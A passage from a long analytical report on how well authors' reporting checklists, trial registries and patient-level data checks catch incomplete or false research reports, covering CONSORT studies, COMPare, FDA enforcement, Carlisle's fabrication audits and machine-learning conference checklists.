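The Nature journals later replaced the confidential checklist with a "reporting summary" that they publish alongside the paper. Nature Communications' *Reproducibility* (2018) explains why that journal followed the others. The journal had usually asked for a checklist at resubmission, treated it mainly as guidance and generally not shown it to reviewers. Its editors had sometimes discovered serious problems only when they asked for more detail late in the process. From September 2018, authors had to complete the summary before peer review, and reviewers saw it in every round. The requirement was still in force in 2023, according to a copy of the policy of the group, now called Nature Portfolio.

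Publishing the summary lets any reader compare it with the paper. But authors might put details in the summary and leave them out of the paper, where most people would look. Neither the NPQIP group nor Han and colleagues tested the summaries, because the papers they studied date from 2015 or earlier. Researchers could now use the published summaries to count false ticks directly, which the NPQIP group could not do.

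## CONSORT checklists compared with the trial reports they describe

Researchers have studied CONSORT, the guideline for randomised trials, for longer than ARRIVE or the Nature checklist. Most studies examine whether trial reports are more complete in journals that endorse it. A few compare authors' completed checklists with their papers, or test what happens when someone reads the checklist and asks for corrections.

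### What endorsement achieved

*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises the review in which trial reports in endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of 27 measures. Only five of those differences were statistically significant at the review's strict 1% threshold, but they included some of the items that matter most for judging bias. Reports in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe adequately how the researchers concealed upcoming treatment assignments, 1.61 times as likely to explain the sample size, and 1.59 times as likely to explain how the researchers generated the random sequence.

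None of the 50 evaluations in the review was a randomised experiment. Turner and colleagues also could not find out whether editors at the endorsing journals checked anything, so "endorsement" covers anything from a line in the instructions to a compulsory form that someone reads. Three of the five authors led the development of CONSORT, but they concede that reporting remained inadequate even in the journals that endorsed it.

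Later studies still found incomplete reporting. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) cites two large overviews of research on adherence to reporting guidelines, in which more than 85% of the included studies found reporting inadequate. *Poor reporting quality of randomized controlled trials comparing treatments of COVID-19* examined 127 reports from the first year of publications on the disease. The reports met 52.4% of CONSORT items on average and 8.6% at worst.

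Some fields report trials more completely. *Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials in Antineutrophil Cytoplasmic Autoantibody–Associated Vasculitis* examined 31 trials in a group of rare blood vessel diseases and found that the median trial met 83% of the items. Of the 20 journals that published these trials, 15 told authors to follow CONSORT and eight asked them to submit the completed checklist or make it available on request. Only one of the 31 trials published its checklist, so readers of the other 30 could not check the authors' answers.

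### Authors' answers checked against their papers

*Trials*, *BMJ Open* and *PLOS ONE* publish the CONSORT checklists that authors submit. For *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported …?* (2018), Blanco, Biggane and colleagues randomly selected 12 trials that these journals published in 2016 and the first half of 2017. They looked at six items that readers need to assess bias, including randomisation, blinding and participants lost during the trial.

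For six of the 12 trials, the authors had filled in the wrong form. These trials needed CONSORT extensions, which cover less common designs such as cluster trials, which assign treatments to whole groups (for example, schools or clinics) instead of to individuals. All the relevant extensions had been available for years, but the authors used the standard form, and the journals accepted it in every case.

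For the other six trials, the researchers compared the form with the published paper. The two matched on all six items in only one trial. The worst mismatches concerned how the trial teams had generated and concealed the random sequence.

Concealing the sequence means keeping the people who enrol participants from knowing which treatment comes next. A doctor who knows that the next patient will receive the placebo might hold back someone she thinks needs the drug, and the two groups would then differ from the start. Under CONSORT, authors should describe the mechanism, such as sequentially numbered containers, and any steps that kept the sequence hidden until assignment. In one of the mismatches, the authors claimed on the form that they had reported this. In the paper, they wrote that two researchers randomised the order of the test conditions for each participant, using one card for each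 possible order, and that "a card was picked blindly for each participant".

A busy editor would probably accept that, because the passage describes a mechanism and includes the word "blindly". But it leaves out who drew the card, whether that person also enrolled the participants, and what prevented a second draw if the first was inconvenient. Blanco and colleagues object that picking a card does not guarantee that the researchers settled the order before treatment began, and that readers could not reproduce the procedure from this description. The team may have concealed the order properly. The entry is still a false tick because the paper lacks information that the item requires, but the authors quite possibly made it in good faith.

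Misunderstanding seems to explain other mismatches too. One paper described a nurse who "randomly opened a preformed envelope", which uses "random" in its everyday sense and omits how the allocation sequence was generated. At the time, the CONSORT item on blinding began with "If done". Blanco and colleagues suggested deleting the phrase because they suspected that some authors took it to mean they didn't have to mention unblinded groups.

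The sample of twelve papers is too small for precise estimates. One of six forms fully matched its paper, so the true share of full matches could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1% to 64%. None of six authors used the right extension, but the true rate of use could still be as high as 46%. The grading was also strict. An item counted as partially inconsistent if the information was in the paper but not at the location given on the form. The researchers compared the form from the original submission with the published version, whose text and page numbers may have changed by then. Some mismatches were therefore not false ticks. The study is good evidence that false ticks get through at journals that publish the forms, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how often this happens.

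Larger studies have tested a vaguer claim, that the authors followed a guideline. *Adherence to PRISMA 2020 statement assessed through the expanded checklist* (Ivaldi, Burgos and colleagues, 2024) examined 67 systematic reviews (papers that gather and assess all the studies on a question) whose authors said they had used PRISMA 2020, the guideline for such reviews. On average the papers met 42.6% of its items, and the best met 76%. The assessors counted an item as met only if the paper included every essential element of it, which lowers the scores. The study shows that the claim is often exaggerated, but not whether papers that make it are better than those that don't, because it scored only papers that did.

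*Reported use of reporting guidelines among JNCI* (Botos, 2018) compares papers whose authors said they had used a reporting guideline with papers whose authors did not. The *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* asked authors about guideline use for 2,209 submissions, and about half said yes. Peer reviewers, who could not see the answers, rated adherence at 3.1 on average for papers whose authors said yes and 2.9 for the others, on a scale with a maximum of 5. Botos calls the association reassuring. But the scale scored "not applicable" as 0, and authors whose work no guideline covers would naturally answer no, so a few extra zeros in that group could produce the whole difference. At best, an author's claim to have used a guideline was very weak evidence of how reviewers would rate adherence.

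### An expert who compares the form with the text

*Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial at *BMJ Open* that randomly assigned 24 manuscripts to ordinary peer review, either alone or with an added check by a CONSORT expert. All 24 had come with a completed checklist, as the journal required.

Two assessors, blinded to group, scored each manuscript on eight core items. Before peer review, the average manuscript adequately reported 4.35 of the eight in the group due for the expert check and 4.85 in the other. More than 40% of the core items were therefore missing or incomplete, even though the authors had just gone through a checklist that covered them. The researchers did not publish a count of the authors' answers to each row, so some authors may have honestly left the rows for missing items blank.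 A submitted checklist could hardly help an editor pick out the well-reported papers, because 24 of the 28 eligible manuscripts that reached peer review included one.

The expert was a doctoral student in statistics who had spent two years working on reporting guidelines. He used each author's form to find the relevant passages, judged whether they contained what CONSORT requires, and wrote a list of requests, each with an example of good reporting from the CONSORT guidance. One sample request was to specify who was blinded and "not just state that it was a double-blind randomised trial". The editor sent the list to the authors in the same letter as the peer reviews.

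After revision, manuscripts in the expert group reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items, compared with 5.68 in the ordinary group. The difference, adjusted for starting scores, was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). The largest gains were in reporting outcome definitions, concealment of assignments, blinding, and results with their precision.

These averages include invented scores for six manuscripts, three in each group, that were never revised because the journal rejected them after review. The researchers gave each one eight minus its starting score, so the worst of the six received the highest final scores. They reasoned that rejecting a badly reported trial is an editorial success, but this means the averages combine measurements of reporting quality with credit for rejections. The results for the 18 revised manuscripts are easier to interpret. In the expert group,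 the average score rose from 5.01 to 7.45, and six of the nine manuscripts reached the maximum. In the ordinary group, it rose from 5.46 to 5.90, and the only manuscript with the maximum score had started with it.

The researchers also calculated that the difference between the groups would disappear in the worst case, where the rejected manuscripts in the expert group would not have improved at all and those in the ordinary group would have become perfect. This is very unlikely, since only three of the nine revised manuscripts in the ordinary group improved, and none of those reached the maximum. A more serious limitation is that the trial involved one expert, one journal and 24 papers. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size could be quite different elsewhere.

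Researchers disagree somewhat about whether an earlier trial supports the result. In that trial, a statistician checked manuscripts against reporting guidelines, in addition to the usual reviewers. Speich and colleagues say that both this trial and the *BMJ Open* trial showed a strong improvement, whereas Blanco and colleagues describe the earlier trial's effect as slightly positive and smaller than its researchers had expected. Blanco's team includes the earlier trial's lead author.

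### What a manual check costs

The expert at *BMJ Open* spent an average of 87 minutes checking each manuscript. The time varied a lot, but badly reported papers did not take noticeably longer than well-reported ones. At that rate, checking 1,000 trial reports would take 1,450 hours, most of a year's work for one person. Checking the roughly 5,000 animal papers that PLOS ONE was publishing each year would need four or five full-time staff. These estimates cover only eight items, not a full guideline, and exclude checking the authors' revisions.

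Few journals have trained staff check manuscripts against reporting guidelines. *A survey exploring biomedical editors' perceptions of editorial interventions* (Blanco, Hren and colleagues, 2019) covered 24 editors from 19 journals. Eleven of the journals required a completed checklist, but only one of those had a trained editor use the guideline to assess completeness before the first decision. The researchers approached editors who knew about reporting guidelines, and only a quarter of those invited took part, so checking is probably even rarer among journals in general. The editors rated a check by trained staff as the most effective of nine measures, but among the harder ones to introduce. They rated asking authors for a form with page numbers as the easiest, which helps explain why so many journals do only that.

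### Asking peer reviewers to check

Peer reviewers already read every manuscript closely, so asking them to check the reporting would take almost no extra resources. Speich and colleagues tested this in two randomised trials. When a manuscript went out for review, the journal emailed the reviewers in one group a list of the ten most important and most poorly reported items, with a short explanation of each. It told them to check whether the manuscript covered each one and to ask the authors for anything missing.

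The first trial involved seven journals and 243 published reports of randomised trials. Papers whose reviewers got the email adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items, compared with 66.6% for the rest (95% confidence interval for the difference: −2.6 to 8.0 percentage points). In the other trial, which covered 178 published trial protocols (the documents that set out a trial's plan), the corresponding figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Both trials were much larger than the experiment at *BMJ Open*, and they rule out all but a small benefit. Even the upper end of the first interval is less than one extra item in ten.

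It is unclear why the reminder failed. Speich and colleagues suggest that reviewers, who work unpaid, ignored the extra task or know no more about reporting guidelines than authors do. Reviewers may also have pointed out the gaps to authors who then failed to fix them. The researchers collected some of the reviewers' comments for a separate analysis, which could distinguish these explanations. The editors in the survey had been sceptical of the idea, partly because they want reviewers to concentrate on whether the research is important and sound.

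Ordinary reviewers miss most gaps in reporting. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) compared the original peer reviews of 119 manuscripts of randomised trials, later published in 24 journals, with new assessments by 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a trial. Each researcher took a short online course and then assessed one manuscript with COBPeer, an online tool that breaks CONSORT items into specific yes-or-no questions. Pairs of experienced researchers provided the correct answers.

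Across eight areas of CONSORT, the newcomers flagged 86% of the real gaps, while the two or three original reviewers of each manuscript together flagged 20%. The newcomers also flagged more of the adequately reported areas, 39% against 23%. They were therefore 2.19 times as likely to flag a real gap as an adequately reported area. For the original reviewers, this likelihood ratio was 0.87, which was statistically indistinguishable from 1, so their complaints about reporting gave no detectable indication of where the gaps were.

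A ratio of 2.19 is still modest. About 40% of the areas were incomplete, and a flag from a newcomer raised the probability that an area was incomplete to about 60%. The ratio also varied widely by item. It was 18 for trial registration, which a reader can confirm by looking for a number, but only 1.06 for harms to participants, because the newcomers flagged nearly every paper. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real but minor omissions, since the tool counted any missing detail as a gap, while the experts counted only gaps that would hinder a systematic review. A false alarm is also easy to resolve if the author can point to the passage.

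The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original reviewers, who had not been asked to check reporting and had the rest of the paper to assess, but it does show that checking reporting needs little seniority. The newcomers were supposed to spend no more than 30 minutes on a manuscript, about a third of the time the *BMJ Open* expert took, although nobody monitored their time. Chauvin and colleagues measured whether the newcomers found the gaps, but not whether authors would have filled them.

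### Tools that help authors write

Another approach is to help authors while they write, before anyone checks the paper. COBWEB, an online writing aid, gives them the same kind of specific prompts that COBPeer uses. Blanco and colleagues report that it produced a moderate improvement in a randomised trial.

*Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting of randomised trials* describes a trial of a similar tool for authors revising a submitted manuscript, at journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require a checklist. Some authors got a checklist tailored to their design, including any extensions it needed, and had to submit it to the editor. The others got only a tool for drawing the diagram of participants. According to Speich and colleagues, the tailored checklist did not make the published papers more complete. Tailoring should have prevented authors from choosing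 the wrong checklist, so the null result suggests that this was not the main obstacle to complete reporting. However, editorial staff often failed to recognise which manuscripts were randomised trials, which may have weakened the test.

Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2021), in *GoodReports*, evaluated a website that recommends a reporting guideline and provides the matching checklist. Authors preparing to submit to *BMJ Open* could reach it through an automated manuscript checker. The researchers compared 20 manuscripts before and after their authors completed the checklist. The average share of required items reported in the methods section rose from 57% to 60%. Five manuscripts improved, 15 did not change, and none was complete. In one manuscript, the assessors found none of the eight items they looked for in the methods section, although its authors had completed the checklist.

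In a survey of authors who had received a recommendation from the site, 198 of 267 (74%) said they had changed their manuscript after using it. The survey and the manuscript comparison covered different authors, few people answered the survey, and some may have edited sections that the assessors did not read. Even so, the gap between 74% and 25% is a reason not to judge a checklist by asking its users whether it helped.

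The site did get more authors to send in a form. Journal staff had to chase 14% of authors who had used the manuscript checker for a form, compared with 30% of the others, although more diligent authors may have been more likely to use the checker. A journal that measured success by the number of forms received would have recorded a clear improvement even though the papers barely changed.

Three of the five improved manuscripts were protocols, although protocols made up only seven of the 20 manuscripts. The numbers are very small, but the pattern fits the timing problem that the PLOS ONE results suggest, because researchers can still change their plans at the protocol stage. Struthers and colleagues concluded that guidance at submission comes too late.

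### The specific request

The table shows each controlled comparison as two percentages. The studies used different items and standards, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

| Measure | Papers | Items reported with it | Items reported without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reads form and paper, then sends specific requests (Blanco and colleagues) | 24 trial reports | 88% | 71% |
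| Reviewers receive a reminder of ten items (Speich and colleagues) | 243 trial reports | 69% | 67% |
| Reviewers receive a reminder of ten items (Speich and colleagues) | 178 trial protocols | 46% | 46% |
| Authors complete a checklist before submission (Struthers and colleagues) | 20 manuscripts | 60% | 57% (same papers, earlier draft) |

Completing the checklist does little to improve reporting, as the PLOS ONE trial also found for animal research. Asking someone to read the paper with a checklist in mind also does little, at least when that person is a busy volunteer. Reporting improved greatly when a trained person told authors exactly what was missing, in an editor's letter sent before acceptance. Authors evidently had most of the missing information and were willing to supply it. All authors who received the requests and had the chance to revise returned their manuscripts on time.

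The *BMJ Open* trial tested the expert's reading and the requests together, so it cannot separate their effects. The expert had to read a manuscript to write specific requests, though, and the reading could change the paper only through those requests. The form's contribution is less certain. The expert used it as an index to the manuscript, which presumably saved time, but no one in the trial did the same job without it. A journal with a trained checker might get similar results without the form.

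If journals keep the form, they could make it more accurate with little effort. Page numbers on the checklist are usually wrong by the time a paper appears, because peer-review revisions and typesetting move the text. Blanco and colleagues proposed in their 2018 study that authors update the numbers to match the final version, which would also remind editors to look up the entries.

A specific request also pressures the author to answer. An author who never concealed the treatment assignments can, when asked how he did it, admit the omission or invent a procedure. The expert at *BMJ Open* saw only the manuscript and the form, so an invented procedure would have earned the same score as a real one.

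## Trial registries and patient-level data as checks on published reports

A trial report can look complete to someone checking it against CONSORT and still mislead. For example, researchers might plan to judge an antidepressant by patients' depression scores at 12 weeks, find no effect, and present favorable scores from six weeks as the main result. Every number in the paper would be correct, and an assessor with only the paper and the checklist would find nothing missing. The assessor could also miss fabrication if researchers invented half of their patients but described them as fully as the real ones.

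A reader needs a trial's original plan to discover whether its outcomes were switched, and public registries have held such plans for years. Discovering invented patients usually requires the individual records behind the averages, which a few journals now ask authors to provide.

### How registration fixes a trial's outcomes

Researchers judge a treatment by measuring outcomes, such as survival or pain after a month. They usually name one or two primary outcomes, on which the verdict mainly depends, and a longer list of secondary ones. If a treatment has no effect, each outcome still has a 5% chance of passing the usual test of statistical significance. With 12 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Outcomes in real trials are correlated, so the true chance is lower, but researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results can often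 find one that makes the treatment look effective.

Registration makes changes to a trial's planned outcomes visible. Researchers enter the outcomes in a public, time-stamped record before the trial starts. They can edit the entry later, but ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry and the world's largest, keeps the old versions. Researchers may change an outcome, often for good reasons, but CONSORT requires them to report and explain the change in the paper.

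A registry entry made after the results are known is not evidence of the original plan, and late registration is common. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials with primary completion dates from 2014 to 2017. Researchers had registered only 64% of them in advance.

### What the COMPare project found

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they looked for a protocol dated before the trial began. If they couldn't find one, they used the registry entry as it stood before the trial began. They listed the planned outcomes and searched for them in the paper and its appendices. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior colleague repeated it. The team counted any openly declared change to those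 outcomes as correct reporting.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Correction letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |
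| All | 67 | 76% | 5.4 | 58 | 23 |

The papers reported only 55% of the planned secondary outcomes. Authors declared only about one in seven of the outcomes they added, leaving 365 undeclared. All five journals were on CONSORT's list of endorsers.

Goldacre and colleagues judged that 58 of the 67 trials (87%) needed a correction, but this figure includes minor lapses, since a single undeclared secondary outcome was enough. Thirteen trials had the more serious failing of leaving out a planned primary outcome altogether. The team did not judge whether any switch in outcomes changed a trial's conclusion. An earlier review that they cite suggests that switching is often biased, as it favoured statistically significant results in half the trials in studies that examined the question.

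The comparison between journals is rough. The *BMJ*'s 25% represents one of four primary outcomes, for example.

### How editors answered the letters

The letters listed the discrepancies and did not speculate about motives. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter sent to them. *Annals* and the *BMJ* posted theirs online at once, and the *BMJ* formally corrected one trial report. *The Lancet* printed most of the letters it received, after an average of 150 days.

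Some editors rejected the standard itself. The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT. The editors of *Annals* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", because a trial's first plan can be poor. It can, but the team did not object to changes that were declared. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said they lacked space, although the average paper in each used space to report several new outcomes without declaring them as new.

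*Annals* made a better point, that registry entries can be vague or out of date. For one trial it published, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol from the same period. Goldacre and colleagues answer that authors should disclose such discrepancies in the paper. Protocols give more detail than registry entries, but only 29 of the 67 trials had a publicly available protocol dating from before the trial.

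The *New England Journal* also argued that any interested reader could compare the paper with the plan. The comparison took the COMPare team one to seven hours per trial. It is also easy to get wrong. According to the team, the journal's own editors confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended, and so denied that an outcome was missing from a hepatitis C trial.

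The team published its coding sheets so that authors and editors could contest them, and it knows of two errors among 756 discrepancies. There may be more, but the criticized journals had a strong incentive to find them.

### A legal duty to post results

Registration also reveals trials whose results never appear. Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many trials (the organisations or people in charge of them) to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last participant's final measurement of the primary outcome. People disagreed for a decade about exactly which trials the law covered, until a rule that took effect in 2017 settled the question. The first results under that rule were due in January 2018.

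DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 (40.9%), late for 964, and not at all for 1,523. Companies had about three times the odds of posting on time as universities and other non-commercial sponsors, after adjustment for other differences. The US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4% of its own trials.

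DeVito and colleagues could measure compliance with software and without the sponsors' help, because the law holds sponsors to the dates they enter in the registry. Missing results are therefore easy to detect, but false results are much harder to detect, and the researchers did not assess the quality of the posted results.

By then, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, could fine a sponsor more than $12,000 a day for each overdue trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement would have brought in over $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no public record of any enforcement. The agency had told them in 2018 that it preferred voluntary compliance and would concentrate on the highest-risk trials.

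The FDA has since done a little more. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 preliminary warnings between 2013 and April 2026. By July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight recipients of formal notices and recorded no fines against them. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA agreed to publish its preliminary warnings after a campaign group petitioned it, but refused to impose fines, citing its discretion. In October 2026, the agency sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*).

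In the newest figure, from an FDA (2026) press release, 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers have no results in the registry. The agency had just sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The share was 36% in 2019, but the drop may not mean that reporting has improved. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the FDA did not disclose which years it examined, and sponsors of older trials have had longer to post results late.

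Independent monitoring has partly filled the gap. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website run by the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford, tracks overdue trials by sponsor and was still being updated in November 2026. This publicity can embarrass sponsors, but the institute has no power to fine them.

### Looking for false data in patient records

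A registered plan and posted results don't show whether a trial's numbers are real. John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, first looked for fabrication in published averages. If researchers assign patients to groups at random, starting characteristics such as age and weight should differ between the groups only by chance. Groups that are far too different or too alike suggest that something went wrong. According to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*, an investigation and 172 retractions followed Carlisle's 2012 analysis of one researcher's trials.

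Averages, however, give an investigator little data to check. A typical paper reports about five baseline characteristics, whereas the spreadsheet behind it has a row for each patient and thousands of cells. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) describes what he found when, as an editor, he asked authors for their spreadsheets. He coloured the cells by value to expose repetition, looked for sequences of numbers that recurred further down a column, examined the digits after the decimal point, and recalculated the averages and tests in the paper.

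He counted data as false if they were copied, impossible or wrongly calculated, whether or not the authors knew. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data would have led to a retraction had someone discovered them after publication.

| Trials submitted, February 2017 to March 2020 | Number | False data | "Zombie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlisle examined a patient spreadsheet | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
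| He had no spreadsheet | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| All | 526 | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |

### Why the comparison overstates the effect of access

The two groups of trials differed from the start. Until March 2019, Carlisle requested spreadsheets only when he had a reason for suspicion, such as odd baseline figures or an author with a record of false data. Half of the 16 he obtained this way contained false data. The journal then began asking for spreadsheets with every trial from seven countries that submitted many manuscripts, including China, India, Egypt and Japan.

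Suspicion alone can't explain the result, because Carlisle still found false data in more than 40% of the 137 spreadsheets from this second period. But the choice of countries may have mattered. Of the 108 spreadsheets from the seven countries, 34 came from trials he called zombies, compared with one of the 29 from elsewhere. The rates of false data of any kind were similar, at 44% and 41%, so the problems he found outside the seven countries were mostly less serious.

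Carlisle was also the only assessor, and he knew who had written each paper. He says the study's most important problem is that it records his opinion. He trusted authors less if they had previously submitted a zombie trial, which is reasonable for an editor but makes the verdicts less independent of one another. He wonders whether this magnified any bias he had against Chinese and Egyptian submissions. He also missed problems. In one trial, he noticed repeated sequences only at the fourth revision, and the authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

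The best evidence that access to patient-level data helps comes from checking the same trials with and without it. Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 had baseline averages that would not have been flagged at the threshold Carlisle discusses. He had edited one of the zombie trials through five revisions without noticing a problem. The journal published it and obtained the spreadsheet the same month, and when he sorted the 536 rows by age, height and weight, he found blocks of copied patients. Access to the data clearly helps a great deal, even if the 20-fold difference in the table exaggerates the benefit.

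Other researchers often quote these results without the denominator. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* says that 44% of all submitted trials had false data and that 26% were entirely fabricated. Those percentages apply only to the trials for which Carlisle had spreadsheets. Among all submissions, 14% had false data and 8% were what he called zombie trials, which could result from incompetence as well as fabrication. The lower figures are probably too low, because Carlisle had no spreadsheet for most of the trials. The true rate at *Anaesthesia* was probably somewhere in between, and nobody knows how typical the journal is.

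A fairer test would request data from all authors. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes a nine-month period in which *Anaesthesia* asked for patient data and statistical code for every trial it sent to peer review. This avoids selecting trials by country or suspicion, although authors can still fail to respond.

A spreadsheet of patient-level data is also weaker evidence than a registry entry in one respect, because authors send it after they know the results. It is another self-attestation, though a far more detailed one. Inventing thousands of plausible values is harder than inventing ten averages, but a careful forger could do it. Ruling out forgery would require comparing the data with hospital records or checking with the patients.

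### Who acts on a discrepancy

Carlisle could not stop authors from submitting a paper elsewhere after his journal, *Anaesthesia*, rejected it. He found that 24 of the trials with false data had later been published, 15 of them zombies. *Anaesthesia* published only three of the 24, two of them after the authors had corrected what he considered minor, unintentional errors. Confidentiality rules prevent editors from warning one another about a manuscript. The journal also struggled to persuade universities and other employers to investigate. It had published one of the zombie trials itself, and after more than a year it was still waiting for the institution's findings.

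A plan dated before the results, or the underlying data, can show that a report is wrong, but the report stands until someone with authority over it acts. The editors who received the COMPare letters had that authority, but several passed the responsibility to others. *JAMA* referred the team to the people who oversee the registries, the *New England Journal* left the comparison to readers, and *The Lancet* left it to the authors to reply. The FDA has explicit legal power to act but has chosen to use it sparingly. In both cases the evidence was public and fairly easy to obtain, so better detection would have changed little.

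Carlisle wants registries, ethics committees and funders to take on a regulatory role. He also argues that journals should examine patient data before they publish any trial, when an editor can simply reject it. Checking each spreadsheet took him hours, and the trial with the copied blocks took more than 24, but he thinks most journals could manage the work with a part-time analyst.

### Tools for judging a published trial

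Systematic reviewers decide which trials to include, so they can act without waiting for a journal or university. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) developed *INSPECT-SR* as a tool for this decision. They narrowed 76 possible checks to 21 through a survey of experts, online meetings and votes. The four groups of checks cover retractions and other notices, the conduct of the trial, its text and figures, and its results.

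Some checks use the registry to see whether the researchers registered the trial late or whether the paper contradicts the entry. Others use arithmetic. For example, if 20 patients each give a whole-number score, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.48 is impossible. The reviewer then rates the trial as having no, some or serious concerns. Wilkinson and colleagues advise leaving out trials with serious concerns and testing whether those with some concerns affect the review's conclusion. When 40 people tested the process, they took a median of 45 minutes per trial.

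Excluding suspect trials can change medical advice. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* describes how assessors used an earlier tool to check 374 trials in 18 systematic reviews by Cochrane, a health research organisation. They concluded that 95 of the trials merited exclusion, and excluding them made an important difference to the conclusions or implications of six reviews. Wilkinson and colleagues also cite ivermectin, a drug that early reviews credited with an impressive reduction in deaths from COVID-19. Those reviews relied on potentially problematic trials, and later, better evidence suggests a modest benefit or none.

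INSPECT-SR does not diagnose fraud, because an honest but fatal error can look the same in a published report. Nobody has measured how often judgements made with it are right, and it is not obvious how to. Wilkinson and colleagues warn against using retractions as the standard, because journals leave many bad trials unretracted. Nearly all the test users thought their judgements were reasonable, which is weak evidence of accuracy. The tool does not use patient-level data, so it probably misses much of what Carlisle found in spreadsheets. A version for reviewers who have such data is in development.

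## Author checklists at machine-learning conferences

In machine learning, an outsider who has a paper's code and data can often rerun the whole experiment, whereas nobody can repeat a drug trial just by obtaining its patient records. Checking a paper against the facts should therefore be easier than in medicine. The field's conferences nevertheless started with the same tool as the journals, a form for authors to complete.

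### The NeurIPS 2019 checklist

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers as journals do. In 2019 NeurIPS, the leading conference in machine learning, received 6,743 submissions, and its organisers required a reproducibility checklist with each one. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, write that the Nature journals' form strongly influenced the checklist. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions such as whether they had clearly described their algorithm, explained how they ran their experiments, and given error bars, which show how much a result varies. If their paper was accepted, they answered again when they sent in the final version.

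Nearly all authors (97%) said they had clearly described their algorithm or model. But 36% said error bars did not apply to their results, although only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical. Some authors who never measured the variation may have been more comfortable answering "not applicable" than "no".

Only one answer, whether authors had supplied code, was compared with the submissions on a large scale. About 40% of authors said they had, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those submissions. The remaining 28.5% may overstate the rate of false answers, because reviewers can overlook a link or an attachment. Fewer than half of the reviewers who reported that code was available said they had looked at it. The presence of code is about the easiest item to confirm, so answers to vaguer questions could be less accurate. Pineau and colleagues list the accuracy of the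 answers among the questions they could not settle.

When the organisers asked reviewers whether the checklist answers had been useful for evaluating the paper, 34% said yes, and some of the others had not read the answers.

### Why "yes" answers went with acceptance

NeurIPS accepted papers more often if their authors had answered "yes" to many of the checklist questions. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, found a similar pattern across 10,405 submissions to four language-processing conferences that used a related checklist in 2020 and 2021. The acceptance rate generally rose with the number of "yes" answers.

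This doesn't show that the checklist improved the papers. Every author had to complete it, so there was no comparison group without a checklist. A team that ran its experiments carefully could truthfully tick more boxes and would probably write a better paper even without a checklist. The paper's topic could also affect both the answers and the reviewers' verdict. Reviewers could see the answers too, and if "yes" answers impressed them, authors had a reason to answer falsely. Pineau and colleagues concede that they have no conclusive evidence that the 2019 programme, which also encouraged authors to share code, improved the quality of papers.

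The pattern did not hold for authors who answered "yes" to everything. The conferences accepted the 664 papers with such forms less often than average, by 3 to 10 percentage points. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of these authors ticked every box to get past the form. Another partial explanation is that answering "yes" to everything includes claiming to have described newly collected data, and the conferences accepted papers with new data about five points less often than other papers. By a rough calculation, that accounts for less than half of the gap.

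One checklist question, meant to catch careless authors, asked whether the paper clearly described its model or method. Almost every paper should, and 96.3% of authors said theirs did. The question can expose authors who answer "no" to every question, but not those who always answer "yes".

Magnusson and colleagues also compared reporting before and after the checklist. Accepted papers did better than a sample of 50 papers from 2018 on eight of ten items. But researchers had read the 2018 papers to get those figures, whereas the later figures came from authors' own checklist answers. False ticks would therefore count as improvement, and Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge that the later figures are probably too high.

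### Publishing the answers

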